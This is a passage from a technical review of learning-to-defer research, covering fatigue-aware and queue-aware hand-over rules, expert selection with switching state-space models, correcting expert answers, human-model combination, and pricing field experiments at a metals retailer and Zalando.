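The equation also needs a correction when people know something that x does not contain. Okati and colleagues let the human prediction depend on x alone, but a specialist who has examined the patient may predict high values for the patients whose true values are high. The last term then becomes Var(h | x) − 2 Cov(h, y | x), where the covariance measures how much the prediction and the true value rise and fall together. This term can be negative, and the shortcut then makes people look less accurate than they are.

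### Tired people and full queues

Human error also depends on how much work a person has already done. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical day has 50. In their model, a person's accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. After the warm-up, the accuracy is

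w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

where ρ is the number of cases the person has taken in the session, ρ_mid is the point halfway down the decline and k sets how steep it is. With one of their sets of parameters and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after ten hand-overs. It falls to 85% after 75 hand-overs and 72% after 100.

Each hand-over therefore raises the human error on later cases, so it may be better to leave a fairly hard case with the model so the person is still fresh for a harder one. The hand-over rule must depend on ρ as well as x. Zhang and colleagues train such a rule by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct decisions and penalising hand-over totals outside a set range. On four image-classification datasets, the rule was more accurate than earlier methods that kept the same share of cases.

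These tests used simulated people who made random mistakes at the rate given by the curve, whatever the image showed. The results therefore concern when to consult someone and cannot show which cases suit that person. The simulation also leaves out recovery during a session, such as after a break.

Fatigue alone does not change what a sufficiently flexible regression model should learn. If cases arrive independently, the number of earlier hand-overs does not help predict the next case's true value once x is known, so the conditional mean is still the best prediction. If the model is too simple to represent the conditional mean, its best fit could differ between the start and the end of a session, because a tired specialist should take fewer cases and leave harder ones to the model.

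A specialist who is still accurate may have no time. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat human review as a queue, with a fixed team, a limited working speed and a cost for every case that waits. Let V(q) be the expected future cost when q cases are waiting or under review. At a given level of model reliability, a case should go to people if

expected cost of the model's error > price of a reading + [ V(q + 1) − V(q) ]

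The bracketed term is the cost of making the queue one case longer. Suppose a specialist's reading costs 1 and the model's expected error on a photograph costs 3. The photograph should go to a specialist if lengthening the queue costs 0.5, but stay with the model if the team is busy and lengthening it costs 4. A fixed cost per hand-over is correct only if the bracketed term never changes.

Wang and Rachev prove that the cut-off rises with the backlog and falls when the model becomes less reliable. An unreliable model therefore sends more work to people, which can overwhelm them. When the arrival rate and the model's unreliability are together too high, no rule can meet the safety standard without letting the queue grow indefinitely. Their theory describes a classification algorithm, but the comparison above uses only the expected cost of an error, so it would work the same way for regression.

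### Learning how forecasts and outcomes move together

An expert's accuracy can also change with conditions. Someone who forecasts demand well in ordinary weeks may do badly during a sudden surge. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for regression. At each step, the system issues its own forecast or pays for one expert's. It then receives the true value, but not the forecasts of experts it didn't consult. The paper cites a 2025 method by Nguyen and colleagues for the related problem of expert predictions missing from a fixed set of training data.

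L2D-SLDS starts with an archive that records each outcome and the forecasts of all available experts. It models these records using hidden quantities that change over time. Some of these affect the outcome and all the experts, and others are specific to one expert. A hidden regime, such as ordinary or disturbed demand, governs how they all change.

Let Y be the outcome and Hₖ the forecast of expert k, both unknown when the system decides. The expected cost of consulting that expert is

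(E[Hₖ] − E[Y])² + Var(Hₖ) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(Hₖ, Y) + βₖ

where βₖ is the fee. Issuing the system's own forecast f costs (f − E[Y])² + Var(Y). The table gives an example in which the outcome has an expected value of 10 and a variance of 9.

| Option | Expected forecast | Variance of forecast | Covariance with outcome | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's own forecast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
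| Expert A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Expert B | 12 | 9 | 8.1 | **5.8** |

Expert A is right on average, but A's forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Expert B's forecasts are 2 too high on average but follow the outcome closely, so consulting B is worthwhile at any fee below 3.2. Replacing each expert's forecasts with their average would give errors of 9 for A and 13 for B, wrongly making A look more accurate.

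After each step, the system updates its estimates for every expert, including those it did not consult. Suppose the forecasts of A and B each have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3 once the outcome is known. If the system bought A's forecast, its new estimates for B's forecast are

- new mean = old mean + (3/4) × (A's forecast − its expected value), and
- new variance = 4 − 3²/4 = 1.75.

If A's forecast is 2 higher than expected, the estimate for B rises by 1.5. B's forecast for that day is no longer useful, but the hidden quantities behind it carry over to the next day, so the update improves the system's estimates of B's next forecast and of the next outcome. The update works the same way for an expert who is temporarily unavailable.

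The system also updates its own forecasts after every outcome, including on steps where an expert answered, so its predictor is trained on all cases. The split affects only which expert forecasts are available to the method.

### When always taking the cheapest option works

L2D-SLDS always chooses the option with the lowest estimated cost. This is usually risky when a system receives only the results of its own choices, because an expert who seems poor may never be chosen again. Montreuil and colleagues therefore study the system's *regret*, its total expected cost minus that of an ideal chooser. The ideal chooser has the same information plus the true expected costs, and can switch experts at every step. They prove that regret over T steps grows no faster than √T in either of two situations, so the average excess cost per step shrinks to zero.

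- *The outcomes are informative enough.* One of the candidate models is exactly right. In addition, a mistake about the difference in cost between two options always shows up as a mistake in predicting the outcome or the cost of the chosen option.
- *The archive is informative enough.* Some candidate models are close to the truth, and the archive has enough evidence against the inaccurate ones before live use begins.

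The first set of conditions fails if an expert changes for reasons particular to that expert. For example, if a specialist takes a training course after months without being consulted, the outcomes of other people's cases don't reflect this. The second set becomes harder to meet the longer the system runs. With 100 times as many steps, the permitted gap between the accurate models and the truth is 100 times smaller by the paper's measure. The model's fitted parameters also stay fixed in use, so a pattern missing from the archive can make every candidate inaccurate.

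The experts in the experiments were four ridge regressions, trained on an early part of each dataset, and no people took part. Montreuil and colleagues compared L2D-SLDS with eight *bandit* methods, which learn the loss of each option from the results of the options they choose. The loss is the squared error on a rescaled outcome plus any fee.

| | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2D-SLDS | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |
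| Best bandit method | 0.966 | 2.768 | 2.360 |
| Steps on which L2D-SLDS consulted an expert | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |

L2D-SLDS cut the cost by about 10% on Jena and by 1–2% on the other two datasets. On Delhi, where the consultation fee was 0.22, it consulted an expert only eight times in 472 steps, so the result depends almost entirely on its own forecasts. Consultations were free on Jena and the third dataset, where the gain came from choosing better among the experts. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee on Jena, the share of steps with a consultation fell to 61% at a fee of 0.8 and to zero at 6.4.

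Always choosing the lowest-cost option also did well in practice. On Jena, two rules that deliberately tried other options raised the cost from 2.50 to 2.77 and 3.07. But the experts here were fixed regressions, and a specialist can get tired or change methods. Relations learned from an archive may therefore predict these experts better than they would predict a specialist.

### Correcting an answer before using it

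In the methods so far, the answer from a person or expert becomes the final prediction. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* instead treats the answer as information that the system can correct. Suppose an expert's answers are always 3 too high, each consultation adds 1 to the loss, and the model's expected squared error is 4. Using the expert's answer unchanged gives a loss of 9 + 1 = 10, which is more than 4, so the system should never consult this expert. If the system subtracts 3 from each answer, the loss is 0 + 1 = 1, which is 3 less than the model's expected loss.

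The paper's method, Response-Aware UCB, has to learn this correction from experience. If the expert answers M, the final prediction is

M + Δ(M − m(x))

where m(x) is the model's own prediction and Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The experiments use a cubic polynomial for Δ. Its constant term can remove a fixed bias, and the other terms can adjust for an expert who exaggerates. The coefficients may also vary with recorded facts about the case. The system must settle on the correction before it buys the answer, and it sees the true value afterwards whether or not it bought one.

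The difficulty is that the expert looks bad until the correction is nearly right. The table continues the example.

| Correction learned so far | Squared error | Error plus fee | Cheaper than the model's 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | No |
| −1 | 4 | 5 | No |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Suppose the first few answers move the correction only to −1. The system then measures a cost of 5, which appears too high to justify consulting the expert, so it stops. It gets no more answers, and the correction stays at −1. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in joint training, where a model never learns the cases that people took over too early. Here the model keeps the cases, and the system never learns how to use the expert.

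Response-Aware UCB therefore tries to estimate the error an expert would have after the best possible correction. It consults an expert only if this score is positive:

estimated model error − estimated error after correction − fee + bonus

The bonus is large when the system has few answers from similar situations, and it shrinks as answers accumulate. With a correction of −1, the first three terms add up to 4 − 4 − 1 = −1. A bonus of 2 raises the score to 1, so the system requests another answer and continues to learn.

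The method also gives less weight to costs observed in unfamiliar situations, where an unfinished correction could distort the estimates most. The paper proves that the total error from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases, so the bonus can be made large enough to allow for it. For a new expert, the system can start with a correction learned from all the experts, then rely more on that expert's own record if that works better.

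With high probability, the method's regret over T steps is at most of order √T · log(T + 1). The comparison is with an ideal chooser that knows the true expected costs and the best allowed correction for each expert. The proof assumes that

- the model's errors and its disagreements with the experts stay within known limits,
- buying an answer does not affect the outcome or the answer,
- a fixed formula gives each expert's best correction from the recorded facts, and
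- the expected errors of the model and of the corrected answers are linear functions of known features.

An expert whose bias drifts for no recorded reason would violate the third assumption. The recorded facts could include the number of cases a specialist has read that day, so the formula could allow for fatigue. However, the ideal chooser considers one case at a time, and the regret would not include the harm that tiring the specialist does to later cases. The method also requires the true value after every case, but a clinic may never learn a patient's true severity.

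The experiments used four streams of cases, again without people. The table compares the method's average cost, including fees, with that of the best of seven methods that use answers unchanged.

| Stream | Experts | Response-Aware UCB | Best method without correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Simulated | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne (minimum temperatures) | Simulated sensors | 4.49 | 4.61 | 2.7% |
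| Jena | Fixed machine-learning models | 3.73 | 4.02 | 7.3% |
| Delhi | Fixed machine-learning models | 2.59 | 2.64 | 1.7% |

Much of this gain probably comes from correcting the answers, and little from the new way of deciding when to request them. Response-Aware UCB requested an answer at every scored step on Jena and Delhi. A simpler rule with the same corrections matched it on every stream except Delhi. The simpler rule also had a bonus for unfamiliar situations, so the comparison does not show that the bonus is unnecessary. In all these tests, the size of the bonus was chosen by trying many settings on validation data, not calculated from the formula in the proof.

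In a separate test on Jena, the share of steps with a purchase fell from 96% to 0.1% as the fee rose to 50 times its original level. The method had the lowest cost at all six fees tried, but its lead at the highest fee was only 0.2%.

### When a person and a model know different things

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that choosing either the person or the model wastes information when each has information the other lacks. In their example, two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four classes a case belongs to. The model has one fact and the person has the other, so each is right half the time. Every hand-over rule based on the model's fact is also right half the time, but a predictor that uses both facts is always right.

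The same thing happens in regression. Suppose y = a + b, where a and b are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The model is given only a and predicts a, while the person sees only b and predicts b. Both have a squared error of 1 on every case, so the team's error is 1 however it divides the cases. Adding the two predictions gives an error of zero. Training the model for its share of the cases would not help, because it already predicts the conditional mean of y given a.

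How much a team loses by using the person's answer unchanged has a simple formula. Let g(x, h) be the average of y among cases with the same x and the same human answer h. Under squared loss, this is the best prediction once the answer is known, and

E[ (h − y)² ] − E[ (g(x, h) − y)² ] = E[ (g(x, h) − h)² ]

The loss is 9 for the expert who is always 3 too high and 1 in the example with a and b. Handing over the case is as good as combining the person's answer with the model's, with zero loss, only if the person's answer is already the best prediction, for instance because they have seen everything the model has and used it well.

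Handing over can also be better than combining when data are scarce. A clinic has to learn g from past cases with human answers, and the learned g will differ from the true one. Combining helps only if the average squared difference between the learned and true g is smaller than the loss in the formula. It may not be if the clinic has only a few hundred answers and the specialist is rarely biased. Combining doesn't save specialist time either, since the clinic needs the specialist's answer either way.

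Pugnana and colleagues train two models, a standard one for the cases it keeps and an enriched one that also receives the person's input. For fixed models, the best rule is a threshold like that of Okati and colleagues, but with the enriched model's expected loss in place of the human error. They tested the approach only on classification, using synthetic data and about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had checked each X-ray for four conditions, and the task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. The simulated expert reported each condition with a probability equal to the share of physicians who had found it.

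When the expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, combining was no better than handing over. When the enriched model received the four shares themselves, combining was up to about 5% more accurate than handing over, and the gain was largest when the system asked for input on 90% of the images. But combining beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when the system asked for input on at least 95% of the images. The shares summarise several physicians' readings, so part of the gain may come from consulting more people.

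Pugnana and colleagues first trained the enriched model, then trained the standard model together with the rule. The system relied too much on the enriched model, so the standard model underfitted. This is another example of a predictor learning too little because the rule sends its cases elsewhere. Adding a penalty of 0.2 for each request during training raised accuracy on the X-rays by up to 16% when the standard model handled 90% of them.

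### Field tests in pricing

None of these methods was tested with people making live decisions. The closest field tests with numerical decisions come from pricing. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) worked with an American metals retailer whose 17 salespeople set a price for each order. For each salesperson, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the profit margin that person would charge, given the order and the client. Each regression imitates past pricing rather than maximizing profit.

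Such a model estimates a person's average decision. This average is a misleading guide to human error, but it can be a good decision in itself because averaging removes variation unrelated to the order. For example, salespeople charged lower margins after days on which clients had accepted many of their quotes.

During the experiment's eight working days, the company randomly assigned 2,075 quotes. For about 60% of them, the salesperson first entered a price and then saw the price recommended by their own model. For the rest, the salesperson got a similar message without a recommendation. Average profit per product line was $105.11 with recommendations and $94.16 without, a difference of over 11%. The gain came from clients accepting more quotes. Salespeople moved their price towards the model's on 19% of lines when they saw the recommendation and on 14% when they did not.

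In the experiment, the model only gave advice, and a salesperson set every final price. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer studied dividing quotes between the model and the salesperson only in a simulation with 11,621 past quotes. They estimated how likely each client was to accept a given price, then trained a random forest to predict whether the salesperson or the model would earn more on a quote.

| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Compared with salespeople |
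|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | $2.42 million | – |
| Models of the salespeople | $2.54 million | +4.9% |
| Models for 68% of quotes, salespeople for 32% | $2.61 million | +7.8% |

Salespeople tended to do better on unusual orders, such as very light, very heavy or multi-product ones. The pricing models were trained on all earlier quotes before the random forest was built, so they were not trained specifically for the 68% of quotes they would price. The same estimates of client behaviour were used to train the forest and calculate the profits, so errors in them could make the division of work look better than it would be in practice.

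In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) randomised whether an algorithm's or a manager's decision took effect. At Zalando, a large European fashion retailer, the algorithm sets discounts and managers can override them. The managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm may miss, but they choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different one for each.

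The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that the company predicted would do relatively badly, based on the difference in expected profit margin between the two prices. Blocking these overrides raised profits. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. This reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profit. In this second experiment, the overrides that the company expected to do well had increased profits.

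These results support choosing between a person and a model by predicting which will do better on each case. They do not show whether the model should be trained differently, because Zalando used its existing pricing algorithm throughout and changed only which overrides took effect.
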